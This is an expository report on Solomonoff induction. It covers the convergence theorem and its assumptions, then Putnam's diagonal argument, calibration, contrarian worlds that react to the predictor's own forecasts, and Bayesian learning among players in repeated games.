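# Solomonoff induction in worlds that contain or react to the predictor

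## What Solomonoff induction guarantees, and for which worlds (1964 to 1978)

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an idealised method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the earlier ones. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the sequence, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and averages the forecasts of all the programs that still fit the data. No computer can do this exactly, but statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists study the method, largely because of a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Under this theorem, if some computer program generates the sequence, with or without coin flips, the forecasts approach the true probabilities and their total error stays below a fixed limit.

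The theorem assumes that the true source of the sequence is among the method's hypotheses. This assumption tends to fail in worlds that contain a second predictor of the same strength and in worlds where the next symbol depends on the forecast. The proof then no longer applies, though the predictor sometimes does well anyway. In other cases, one can prove that it fails. In some worlds the proof does apply, but several different forecasts would each make themselves true, and the theorem does not determine which of them will come about.

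### Programs as hypotheses

At each step, the predictor has seen a finite string x of 0s and 1s and must give a probability that the next bit is 1. One can rewrite many other problems in this form. Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that classification, curve fitting and concept learning all reduce to continuing a sequence.

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) suggested basing a string's probability on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. A universal Turing machine is a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, which can imitate any other computer given the right program. Solomonoff acknowledged in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, made the idea mathematically precise around 1970.

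In the modern version one feeds the machine an endless tape of random bits, each the result of a fair coin flip. The machine reads the tape bit by bit and writes output bits, which it can never erase. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Since a particular program of ℓ bits has a chance of 2^(−ℓ) of standing at the start of a random tape, this comes to

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

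"Minimal" means that the program would no longer produce x if one dropped its last bit, which prevents double counting. The forecast is then a ratio. Writing x1 for the string x followed by a 1,

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x).

The Solomonoff predictor, or M for short, is the predictor that forecasts by this rule.

Suppose only three programs matter. A 5-bit program prints zeros forever, an 8-bit program prints 0101... forever, and a 12-bit program prints ten zeros and then ones forever. Their weights are 1/32, 1/256 and 1/4096. If the second bit of the data is 0, it rules out the alternating program. After ten zeros, the other two programs still fit the data but predict different next bits. Their weights are in the ratio 128 to 1, so the predictor gives another zero a probability of 128/129, or about 0.992. If the next bit is 1, the predictor drops the 5-bit program and relies only on the 12-bit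 one from then on.

A program can use the rest of the random tape as coin flips, so M includes biased coins, dice and noisy processes as well as deterministic patterns. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives an equivalent description that is often more convenient. Up to a constant factor, M is a weighted average of probability distributions ν, each with weight 2^(−K(ν)). K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length in bits of its shortest description on the chosen machine. The distributions with positive weight make up the predictor's hypothesis class. In this report, a "world" is a distribution over sequences, and μ (mu) is the true one.

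### Semimeasures, dominance and levels of computability

In an ordinary probability distribution over sequences, called a measure, the probability of x equals the probability of x0 plus the probability of x1. This does not hold for M, because some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more. If a quarter of all random tapes led the machine to print 01 and then nothing more, the probabilities of 010 and 011 would add up to 1/4 less than the probability of 01. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that may lose some of the total in this way. One can read the missing part as the chance that the sequence stops, but *Solomonoff Induction*, a chapter by the philosopher of science Sterkenburg (2026), treats it mainly as a technical concession needed to get a class of hypotheses with a universal member. Solomonoff preferred to rescale M so that the loss disappears.

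The theorem depends mainly on a property called dominance. A predictor dominates a hypothesis ν if there is a constant c above zero such that the predictor gives every string at least c times the probability that ν gives it. The constant may depend on ν but not on the string. For example, a fair coin gives each string of n bits the probability 2^(−n). If a 6-bit program tells the machine to copy the rest of its input to the output, then a program of n + 6 bits can produce any given string of n bits. M therefore gives that string at least 1/64 of its probability under the fair coin, whatever the length n.

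The remaining terms describe how close one can get to a number by calculation.

A quantity is *computable* if a program can calculate it to any desired precision. The probability that a coin with bias 1/√2 lands heads four times in a row is computable, and so is almost every probability that statisticians use.

A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that converge to it. An example is the number that is 1 if a given program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. To estimate it, one runs the program, answers 0 while it is running, and switches to 1 if it halts. The answer is eventually right, but nobody can tell whether a 0 is final while the program is still running. M(x) is also lower semicomputable, because one can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever a new minimal program of ℓ bits prints x.

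A quantity is *limit-computable* if a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on it, possibly after moving up and down. The forecasts of M are only limit-computable, because they are ratios of two rising totals. Suppose the total is 4/16 for x and 3/16 for x1, which gives a forecast of 0.75. If we then find a program that prints x0 and has weight 2/16, the total for x rises to 6/16 and the forecast falls to 0.5. A later discovery may raise it again, and we never know how far off the current estimate is.

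### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff's *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008) restates the theorem he proved in *Complexity-Based Induction Systems* (1978). The theorem assumes that the sequence is drawn from a computable measure μ.

1. **Dominance.** A random tape has a chance of about 2^(−K(μ)) of beginning with a description of μ, after which the machine can use the remaining bits to draw a sequence from μ. So for every string x, M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

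2. **Logarithms.** Rearranging gives ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2. The left side has a natural meaning. Log loss charges a forecaster −ln q whenever the symbol that occurs had probability q in the forecast. The left side is the total log loss of M on x minus the total log loss of a forecaster who knows μ and uses it. This gap can never exceed K(μ) ln 2, however long the string.

3. **Splitting the total.** The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per step. Taking the average over sequences from μ turns each term into the relative entropy between the true probabilities at that step and the forecast. Relative entropy is the extra log loss one should expect from forecasting with the wrong distribution, and it is never negative. The expected relative entropies therefore add up to at most K(μ) ln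 2 over the whole infinite sequence.

4. **Pinsker's inequality.** For a single bit, the squared difference between the true probability and the forecast is at most half the relative entropy. If the truth is 0.5 and the forecast 0.9, for instance, the squared difference is 0.16 and half the relative entropy is about 0.26. The probability missing from M does no harm here, because giving less to a symbol can only increase the log loss.

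Putting the steps together,

the expected sum over all t of (M(1 | x up to t) − μ(1 | x up to t))² ≤ K(μ) ln 2 / 2.

Step 1 needs some qualification. Solomonoff proved the theorem for the rescaled version of M, and Péter Gács later extended it to M as defined above, with a larger constant. The figure K(μ) ln 2 is exact for the weighted average with weights 2^(−K(ν)); for M itself, Hutter gives it only within an additive constant that depends on the machine. Hutter also proves convergence slightly differently, using the Hellinger distance (which compares the square roots of probabilities) instead of Pinsker's inequality.

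Suppose the shortest description of the true world takes 100 bits. The expected sum of squared errors over the entire future is then at most 100 × 0.693 / 2, or about 34.7. An error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,470, or about a third of one per cent of the steps in a million-bit sequence. The limit is about 139 for errors above 0.5 and nearly 347,000 for errors above 0.01. Because the expected sum is finite, the error also goes to zero with probability 1 under μ.

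Hutter also bounds the losses from decisions based on M. Suppose someone uses M to choose actions and suffers a loss between 0 and 1 at each step. The square root of their expected total loss exceeds that of a decision maker who knows μ by at most √(2 K(μ) ln 2), which is about 11.8 when K(μ) is 100 bits. In that case, if the decision maker who knows μ has an expected total loss of 10,000, the user of M has one of at most about 12,500, or 25 per cent more. If the expected loss with knowledge of μ is a million, the excess is at most about 2.4 per cent.

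The theorem limits the number of large errors but not their timing, and Hutter points out that it guarantees nothing about the very next symbol. For example, after n ones in a row, M gives a zero a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is larger when n has a short description. M therefore assigns a higher probability to a break in the pattern after 2^20 ones than after a number of similar size that has no short description. The bound on total error limits these spikes, since they count towards the sum.

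### Which worlds the proof covers

Step 1 requires μ to be in the hypothesis class. If μ has no finite description on the machine, no program represents it, its weight is zero, and the inequality reduces to M(x) ≥ 0. Steps 3 and 4 work for any pair of distributions, but without a positive lower bound from step 1 they give no guarantee. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses the word "realizable" for the assumption that the source of the data belongs to a known countable class of candidates. The assumption is common in learning theory, and with a class this large it seems at first to rule out very little.

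The class contains every computable measure. The proof does not require that successive symbols be independent, that only the recent past matter, or that the rules stay the same over time. The theorem therefore holds for a world that reacts to past symbols in any way a program could. For example, the chance of a 1 might equal the share of 0s so far, so that 1s become less likely as their share grows. This rule takes a few lines of code, so K(μ) is small and M learns it quickly. The theorem also covers abrupt changes. Solomonoff considers a questioner who asks about algebra for a long time and then turns without warning to linguistics. Errors will jump at the switch, but a source that can answer questions on both subjects is a single source with a longer description, and the bound grows accordingly.

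A world that contains a forecaster and responds to its forecasts poses no problem for Solomonoff induction if the forecaster is computable. For example, Laplace's rule gives the probability of a 1 after n bits with k ones as (k + 1)/(n + 2). A program can compute this rule, so a world that consults it can also be a program. Problems arise when the forecaster inside the world is M, which is not computable.

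The reason is that M is not computable. Calculating M(x) exactly would require knowing, for every program that has so far printed only part of x, whether it will ever print the rest. No general procedure can decide this, for the same reason that none can decide which programs halt. The theorem also implies that M is not computable. If M's forecasts were computable, a program could generate the contrarian world, which always produces whichever symbol M gives the lower probability. The theorem would then guarantee that M learns to predict this sequence, which contradicts how the sequence was built.

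Levin's class contains all lower semicomputable semimeasures, including M, so M is a hypothesis in its own mixture. This does not mean that M can model a world containing a copy of itself, that is, a second predictor of the same kind and strength. The copy affects the world through its forecasts, which are the ratios described earlier. These ratios are limit-computable, but Sterkenburg gives a short proof that they are not lower semicomputable, a result he credits to Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter. A world whose next symbol depends on them will in general have no program in the mixture. Later work tries to close this gap by giving the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

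M can succeed even when the world is missing from the class. For example, no program describes a coin whose bias is an incomputable number, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. But Laplace's rule learns the bias of any coin from the observed frequency. That rule corresponds to a computable measure, so M dominates it, and the total log loss of M can exceed that of Laplace's rule only by a constant. Hutter shows more generally that M does at least about as well as the standard mixtures over continuous families of distributions, including their incomputable members. Worlds that contain a copy or a contrarian therefore have to be examined case by case to find out whether M fails.

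### What the guarantee justifies

Philosophers have asked how much of the problem of induction this theorem solves, that is, the problem of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Rathmanner and Hutter, who advocate Solomonoff induction, write that one can argue that the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference "is solved". Sterkenburg is much more sceptical, and he distinguishes two things that "universal" might mean.

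M's forecasts converge in every computable world. Calling M universally reliable for this reason assumes that nature is computable. Hutter accepts this assumption and remarks that a non-computable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the view that Turing machines capture everything one can effectively calculate. Sterkenburg finds the claim that nature is computable hard to evaluate. He adds that someone who needs only reliability, and does not mind an incomputable predictor, could average over the computable measures directly and avoid semimeasures.

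The other reading requires no assumptions about nature. Perhaps no method can be guaranteed to succeed in every world, but one might still do about as well as any other method people could use, on any sequence. Step 2 of the proof gives a guarantee of this kind, since the log-loss bound holds on each individual string. But people can use only computable methods, and M is not computable. Sterkenburg considers the reply that people can still use M by approximating its forecasts. A forecaster, however, has to stop calculating and announce a number. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and no computable predictor succeeds in all computable worlds. If no program could make that decision, people cannot use the method. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

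He also doubts that the theorem supports Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. M converges because of dominance, which any assignment of positive weights to the hypotheses would secure. The preference for short programs affects the size of the bound. Hutter considers this effect more important, because no other weighting that has a short program of its own improves on 2^(−K(ν)) by more than a constant, and for most worlds a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable. That seems a fair defence of the weights as a default choice, although the measure of simplicity depends on the same machine whose selection is in question.

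Another complaint is that M depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so complexities on two machines differ by at most the length of the translator. The translator can be long. If it takes 300 bits, a world that takes 100 bits to describe on one machine may take 400 on another, and the bound on squared errors rises from about 35 to about 139. Sterkenburg notes that, depending on the machines chosen, two versions of M can differ by any factor in the probability they give a particular string, and that for every pair of versions there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. Solomonoff saw the choice of machine as an opportunity to build in prior knowledge by giving useful concepts short codes.

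The usual defence against relativity is that in a computable world all versions of M converge on the true probabilities, so the initial choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. The usual defence against incomputability is that M can be approximated. Sterkenburg relays an argument that a defender cannot use both. A computable approximation lacks the universal convergence that was supposed to make the choice of machine unimportant, and two such approximations may disagree indefinitely about data from the same computable source.

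## Sequences built from the predictor's own forecasts (1963 to 2011)

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* appeared, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. Putnam showed how to use any computable predictor's forecasts to build a sequence in which each outcome is the one the predictor rated less likely. Variants of this construction show that no forecaster can guarantee calibration, and that M can fail in a world that contains a copy of M.

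### Putnam's argument

Putnam was attacking the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define the degree to which a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis. A computer could use such a definition to extrapolate from data, so Putnam regarded a correct definition as the design of a "cleverest possible" learning machine. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), analyses Putnam's case against such a machine, which rests on two requirements. The machine should learn every computable pattern, in the sense that its probability for the correct next symbol eventually rises above one half and stays there. It should also be computable itself. (Putnam asked for slightly less than this. For any computable pattern, one should be able to calculate how many more confirming cases would bring the probability above one half.)

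No predictor meets both requirements. For any computable predictor p, a program can calculate p's probability that the first bit is 1, then write 0 if this is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The program shows p the bit, calculates p's next forecast, and continues in the same way. The resulting sequence is computable, but p never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern.

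Laplace's rule, which forecasts a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n bits, gives a simple example. Its first forecast is 1/2, so the sequence begins with 1. The forecast then rises to 2/3, so the next bit is 0. This returns the forecast to 1/2, and the next bit is 1 again. The sequence is therefore 101010..., a pattern most people would recognise after a few bits. Laplace's rule never detects it because its forecasts depend only on the number of ones and zeros, not their order.

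Putnam gave the example of a law that puts red at the prime-numbered positions. He held that existing scientific methods could establish this law, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods should be able to establish it too. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He did not think a method had to learn every computable pattern, and he would consider only laws in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones.

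Putnam also believed that scientists escape the argument because they rely on theories that people propose. In his version of the hypothetico-deductive method, a scientist keeps a list of proposed hypotheses and predicts with the first one that agrees with all the data so far. This method eventually settles on the true computable hypothesis if anyone ever proposes it. Sterkenburg objects that Putnam compares this general scheme with a specific method. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's construction defeats it. If their source is left open, a Bayesian can also leave open which hypotheses to average over. The objection seems right, and it means that Putnam's result applies to computable methods in general, whether or not they use probabilities.

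### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when she forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability she gives. This is a modest requirement, since someone who knows only that it rains on 30 per cent of all days can meet it by forecasting 30 per cent every day. The statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a Bayesian forecaster must be certain, under her own prior, that she will be calibrated in the long run. Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no prior can guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of weather.

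Putnam's construction shows why. Suppose it rains whenever the forecaster gives rain a chance of 50 per cent or less, and stays dry otherwise. Her average forecast is then at most 50 per cent on the rainy days and above 50 per cent on the dry days. At least one of these two groups of days grows without end, so the error in that group does not average out.

If she uses Laplace's rule, rainy and dry days alternate. The forecast is exactly 50 per cent on every rainy day. On the dry days it is 67, 60, 57 per cent and so on, falling towards 50. Overall, it rains on half the days and the average forecast is close to a half, so the mistake appears only when one sorts the days by forecast.

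This argument works for any rule that turns past weather into a definite forecast, whether or not a computer could follow the rule. It therefore applies to M, which is not calibrated on some sequences. Putnam's argument, by contrast, needs a computable predictor. If the predictor is not computable, the sequence that defeats it may not be computable either, and the predictor was never required to learn uncomputable sequences.

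### How M escapes Putnam, and at what price

M learns every computable pattern, by the convergence theorem, but is not computable. Sterkenburg compares how M avoids a contradiction with a familiar step in the theory of computation. Suppose a program could list every function on whole numbers that can be computed for every input. We could then define a new function whose value at i is one more than the i-th function's value at i. This function would also be computable for every input, but it would differ from every function on the list, so no program can produce such a list. The problem disappears if the list may include programs that never finish on some inputs, because where the i-th program gives no answer for i, the new function has no value either.

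Semimeasures make the same concession for probabilities, which is why their class can include M, a member that dominates all the others.

However, M belongs to this class only as an assignment of probabilities to whole strings. Its forecasts are not lower semicomputable, which Sterkenburg proves by a variant of Putnam's argument. Suppose a program could produce estimates of M's forecasts that only ever rise towards the true value. One could then use it to build a computable sequence made of runs of ones, each followed by a 0. To find the length of each run, one estimates the probability that M gives to another 1 after each possible number of ones, until some estimate exceeds 1/2. This will happen because M would learn an endless run of ones. The true forecast is then also above 1/2, since the estimates never exceed it, and the 0 is placed at that point. The sequence therefore contains infinitely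 many zeros, each at a point where M gives a 1 more than half the probability. This contradicts the convergence theorem, so no such program exists.

Accepting all limit-computable predictors as methods would include M, whose forecasts are still limit-computable, but Putnam's construction would apply again. A universal method should then do about as well as any limit-computable predictor, but a machine that could decide which programs halt could calculate the forecasts of any such predictor and build a sequence against it. Sterkenburg notes that the same thing happens at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of computability.

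### A world that does the opposite of M's forecast

Suppose the world contains a copy of M that receives the same history as M. The world outputs whichever bit the copy assigns the lower probability, or a 1 if there is a tie. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) describe a contrarian world of this kind for their own variant of M, and remark that one could do the same to a real predictor.

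Let z be the sequence that this world produces. z is deterministic but not computable, because M learns to predict every computable sequence. The proof of the convergence theorem therefore does not apply to this world, but a short calculation shows what M does.

Write q_t for the probability that M gives to the t-th bit of z just before it appears. The forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to at most 1, so the smaller one is at most 1/2, and this is the one that belongs to the bit the world outputs. M's probability for the first n bits is the product of n such forecasts, so

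M(z_1 ... z_n) = q_1 · q_2 · ... · q_n ≤ 2^(−n).

Dominance gives a lower limit. The fair coin is among M's hypotheses and gives every string of n bits the probability 2^(−n). For some constant c above zero, therefore,

M(z_1 ... z_n) ≥ c · 2^(−n).

Multiplying both inequalities by 2^n gives

c ≤ (2q_1) · (2q_2) · ... · (2q_n) ≤ 1.

No factor in this product exceeds 1, so if infinitely many of the q_t were below 0.49, infinitely many factors would be below 0.98 and the product would go to zero. But the product never falls below c, so only finitely many of the q_t are below 0.49. The same reasoning works for any other number below 1/2, so q_t tends to 1/2. The forecast for the other bit lies between q_t and 1 − q_t, so it also tends to 1/2.

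The fair coin in the earlier example has a 6-bit program, so c is 1/64. M then gives the correct bit a probability below 0.4 at most 18 times in the infinite sequence, and below 0.49 at most 205 times.

The seriousness of this failure depends on what M is compared with. With logarithms to base 2, log loss is measured in bits, and a forecast of 1/2 loses one bit. On the first million symbols of z, M loses between 1,000,000 and 1,000,006 bits, which is almost as good as the loss of exactly 1,000,000 for someone who treats the world as a fair coin. But this world contains no randomness, so someone who knew the rule and could calculate M's forecasts would lose nothing, while M loses about one bit per step forever.

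No computable predictor does much better than M on z. M's total loss exceeds that of a computable predictor ν by at most about K(ν) bits on any sequence, so ν must lose at least about n − K(ν) bits on the first n symbols of z. The share of ones must therefore approach one half. If 60 per cent of the first million bits were ones, a predictor that always gave a 1 the probability 0.6 would lose only about 971,000 bits, about 29,000 fewer than M. The bound rules this out, because such a predictor has a short description and its K(ν) is far below 29,000 bits. The sequence z is also random in the sense of Per Martin-Löf, the standard definition for individual sequences, which requires a sequence to pass every computable statistical test, so a fair coin is a good model of this world for a computable observer.

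M does much worse when someone uses it to guess bits. A person who always bets on the bit to which M gives the higher probability loses every bet (apart from ties), while tossing a coin would win about half of them. The log loss does not show this, because the forecasts are so close to 1/2 that they imply an error rate of nearly half. Rescaling M so that its two forecasts add up to 1 does not help, because it multiplies both by the same factor and so leaves the same bit less likely.

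### A rule for every second bit

The contrarian world goes against every forecast. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, study a world that looks much easier to predict. Each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits may be anything, as in 00 11 11 00 11. Their motivation was machine classification, in which the data alternate between, say, an image of a character and its label. A fairly simple rule may determine the label from the image even if no computable process chose the images. Hutter had asked in 2004 whether M would learn such a partial rule, and experts had tried for several years without settling the question.

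If the odd bits come from coin flips or any other computable source, the whole sequence has a computable source and M learns the rule. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence whose odd bits are chosen so that M never becomes permanently confident of the even bits. They built it in three stages, using approximations to M's own probabilities.

The first stage produces a finite string after which M assigns little probability to any further bit. For a fixed number n, the procedure starts with the empty string and runs a program that estimates M from below. When the estimate for one of the two possible continuations exceeds 2^(−n), the procedure appends the other bit and repeats from the longer string. Each step discards a continuation with probability above 2^(−n). The discarded probabilities sum to at most 1, so there are fewer than 2^n steps, and after the last one the procedure waits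 forever.

Let s be the string at that point. M gives each of s0 and s1 at most 2^(−n). But s is much more probable, because a program can carry out the whole procedure given n, and n has a short description. Apart from constant factors, M(s) is at least 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is at most about 2 log₂ n. For n = 100, this lower bound is about 2^(−13), while M(s0) and M(s1) together come to at most 2^(−99). The forecasts for 0 and 1 after s therefore add up to at most about 2^(−86). Nearly all of M(s) comes from programs that print s and then stop printing, including the program that constructed s.

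The second stage joins such strings into an infinite sequence. The bits already written affect M's forecasts after the next string only by a factor that can be bounded in advance, and a large enough n for the next string outweighs it. The sequence then has infinitely many places where M assigns a probability close to 1 that no more bits will follow.

The third stage writes every bit twice. A program that prints the first k bits of the original sequence and then stalls is easy to convert into one that prints the doubled version and stalls just before repeating the last bit. At infinitely many places where the doubling rule determines the next bit, M therefore assigns at least a fixed share of its probability to the sequence stopping. Its probability for the correct bit at those places stays below 1 by at least that share, so it does not converge to 1.

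This is a much milder failure than the one in the contrarian world. Lattimore and colleagues remark that M's probability for the correct even bit always stays above some positive constant, and their theorem on the normalised version implies that M's probability for the wrong bit goes to zero. Someone who always bets on the more probable value of the next even bit under M will therefore win every such bet from some point on.

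The normalised version divides each of the two forecasts by their sum, which removes the probability of the sequence stopping. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the probability it gives the correct even bit converges to 1. Because the rule is computable, one can modify any program that prints the history so far and then breaks the rule, so that it checks its own output and halts at the first violation. The modified program specifies a single finite string, including where it ends. Specifying a string together with its end is harder than printing it as the start of something longer. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky had shown, in a result still unpublished at the time, that the total weight of the programs that specify x together with its end becomes negligible compared with M(x) as x grows along any infinite sequence.

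The last step of the proof uses the fact that flipping the last bit of a finite string changes the length of its shortest description by at most a constant. The rule-breaking programs therefore have at most a constant times the weight of the programs that print the correct string and halt, and this weight is negligible compared with M's probability for the correct string. The same proof gives the result for any computable rule that predicts some bits, declines to predict others, and is never wrong. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the result no longer holds if the program for the rule may run forever instead of declining.

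Dominance alone does not prevent the failure of the original M. One of M's hypotheses generates the odd bits by coin flips and repeats them at the even positions, which limits M's total loss over all the bits. But M may predict the odd bits better than the coin does, and this gain can offset repeated losses on the even bits. A better comparison would be with a hypothesis that uses M's own forecasts for the odd bits and the rule for the even bits. It would differ from M only on the even bits, so dominance would limit M's loss there. But such a hypothesis contains a copy of M, and M's class does not in general include it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) makes this comparison valid for a predictor whose hypotheses may use its forecasts.

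### Weaker predictors, copies and time limits

M still predicts well in a contrarian world if the world reacts to a weaker predictor's forecasts instead of M's. Suppose a 1,000-bit program calculates the forecasts of a weaker predictor p, and another 50 bits tell the machine to output whichever bit p considers less likely. A program of about 1,050 bits then describes the world. By the convergence theorem, M's squared errors add up to at most about 364 over the whole future, and its total log loss is at most about 1,050 bits. On the same sequence, p's log loss is at least a million bits after a million steps. The world can also contain thousands of computable predictors that respond to one another, as long as a program can simulate them all.

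M can predict a world well even if that world contains a copy of M. After a long enough run of zeros, M always assigns another 0 a probability above one half. Suppose a world prints that many zeros and from then on outputs whichever bit a copy of M assigns the higher probability. That bit is always 0, so the world produces the sequence 000..., which has a very short program. The theorem therefore applies, and M predicts the sequence well. The theorem applies whenever the resulting distribution is computable, even if the world uses an incomputable mechanism to produce it.

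Nobody can run M, so people who want to use it limit the length and running time of its programs. A predictor might average over all programs of up to 20 bits and allow each one 1,000 steps per forecast. There are about two million such programs, so one forecast may take two billion steps. This predictor is computable, so M easily learns a contrarian world built against it. The predictor does not learn that world, because none of its programs can carry out the two billion steps within the 1,000-step limit.

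One can also prove this without counting steps. If one of the hypotheses generated the contrarian sequence with certainty, it would have a weight of at least 2^(−20), so the predictor would give every initial stretch of the sequence at least this probability. But in the contrarian world, the predictor's probability for the first n bits is at most 2^(−n), which is less than 2^(−20) from the 21st bit on. If the fair coin is among the hypotheses, the earlier calculation applies, and the forecasts again tend to 1/2.

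A predictor allowed several billion steps and slightly longer programs could learn this world, but one could then build a contrarian world against that predictor, and so on. A predictor that runs all its hypotheses generally needs more time than any one of them, so it cannot be one of them. Two such predictors with the same limits cannot fully simulate each other, even though both are ordinary computer programs.

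Giving the predictor incomputable resources does not remove the problem. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that an idealised Solomonoff predictor needs a halting oracle, a device that reports whether a given program will ever finish, to avoid getting stuck on hypotheses that run for ever. But the oracle works only for ordinary programs, which cannot use the oracle themselves. If the hypotheses may use it too, the predictor needs a stronger oracle, which its hypotheses again lack.

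They also consider a device that covers programs which can query the device itself. It reports the output of any program that finishes and may give either answer for a program that does not. A program can then query the device about the program's own output and return the opposite of the answer, so no device can answer correctly. They solve this by letting the device answer at random in such cases, which turns the contrarian world into a fair coin.

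## Bayesian players who must predict each other (1993 to 2009)

Game theorists met a version of the problem of the copy. When two people play a game many times, each chooses a move based on a prediction of what the other will do, which in turn depends on the other's prediction of the first player's move. From the 1990s on, economists asked whether players who start with different beliefs and learn by Bayes' rule can learn to predict each other despite this circularity. They found one condition under which the players succeed, and several proofs that the condition is very hard to meet.

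### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, players A and B each show one side of a coin at the same time. A wins a dollar from B if the sides match and loses a dollar to B if they differ.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | A +1, B −1 | A −1, B +1 |
| A shows tails | A −1, B +1 | A +1, B −1 |

Suppose A thinks B will show heads with probability p. Heads then earns A an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and tails earns 1 − 2p. So A should show heads if p is above 1/2 and tails if it is below, and the two choices are equally good only if p is exactly 1/2. B wants the sides to differ, so B's rule is the reverse.

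If A puts the chance that B will show heads at 0.7, A will certainly show heads. If B foresees this, B shows tails, and A's forecast is badly wrong. If A foresees that B will show tails, A shows tails as well, and B is wrong instead. For any pair of definite moves, one player would gain by switching. The reasoning settles only if both players toss fair coins and both know it, because neither can then gain by doing anything else.

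A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, a player might gain by doing so, but never more than a small amount epsilon. The only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to toss a fair coin in every round, even if the game repeats forever. In equilibrium, players can have correct beliefs about each other's strategies and no reason to change their own, but the concept doesn't explain how players who begin with other beliefs would get there.

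### When Bayesian players learn to predict each other

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) gave a sufficient condition. In their model, the players repeat a game forever. Each knows his own payoffs and values early payoffs more than late ones. A strategy gives the probabilities of a player's next move after every possible history. Each player has a prior over the strategies the others might be using, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a strategy that maximises his expected payoff.

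The players' priors contain a grain of truth if each gives positive weight to the strategies that the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that players with such priors learn to predict future play, and that their play comes to resemble an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, for any epsilon above zero.

The first half of this result works much like Solomonoff's theorem. If A gives B's actual strategy a prior weight of 1/1000, A's forecasts give every possible course of play at least 1/1000 of its true probability. This is dominance, with the prior weight as the constant. If B has two moves to choose from, the rest of Solomonoff's proof limits the expected sum of A's squared errors over the whole infinite game to ln(1000)/2, about 3.5. Kalai and Lehrer instead relied on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which covers forecasts of the entire future as well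 as of the next move.

The second half follows from optimisation. A player who makes the best reply to a nearly correct forecast makes nearly the best reply to what the others are doing. If every player does this, no one can gain much by changing strategy.

The survey article *Belief Learning* adds some qualifications. If the others randomise, a player learns the probabilities of their moves but not which moves they will make. Players may also remain wrong forever about how an opponent would respond to a move that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer showed in a companion paper that one can change the strategies at these unvisited points to get a true equilibrium with the same course of play. The theorem also does not show which equilibrium the players will reach. A repeated game between patient players usually has a great many, some much worse for everyone than others.

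The grain of truth is sufficient but not necessary. It is enough that every player gives positive probability to every set of courses of play that has positive probability under the strategies in use. This weaker condition matters for universal predictors because a player can be wrong about the opponent's strategy as a whole and still have given weight to everything the opponent actually does.

### A class that contains its own best replies

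The theorem applies to players who optimise only if each gives some weight to strategies that are best replies to beliefs of this kind. Kalai and Lehrer gave an example where this condition holds, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) discusses the example as a basic case.

The game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round both players choose to cooperate or defect. Let each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each round of delay multiplies payoffs by 0.9. The grim-trigger strategy g_t cooperates before round t and defects from round t on, but if anyone defects earlier, it defects in every later round. The class consists of g_1, g_2, g_3 and so on, together with g_∞, which never defects first.

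Suppose a player is sure that the opponent uses one of these strategies but doesn't know which. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well. Until then, both players have always cooperated, so the player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever. Planning to defect first in round t means playing g_t, and planning never to defect first means playing g_∞, so some best reply is in the class whatever the prior.

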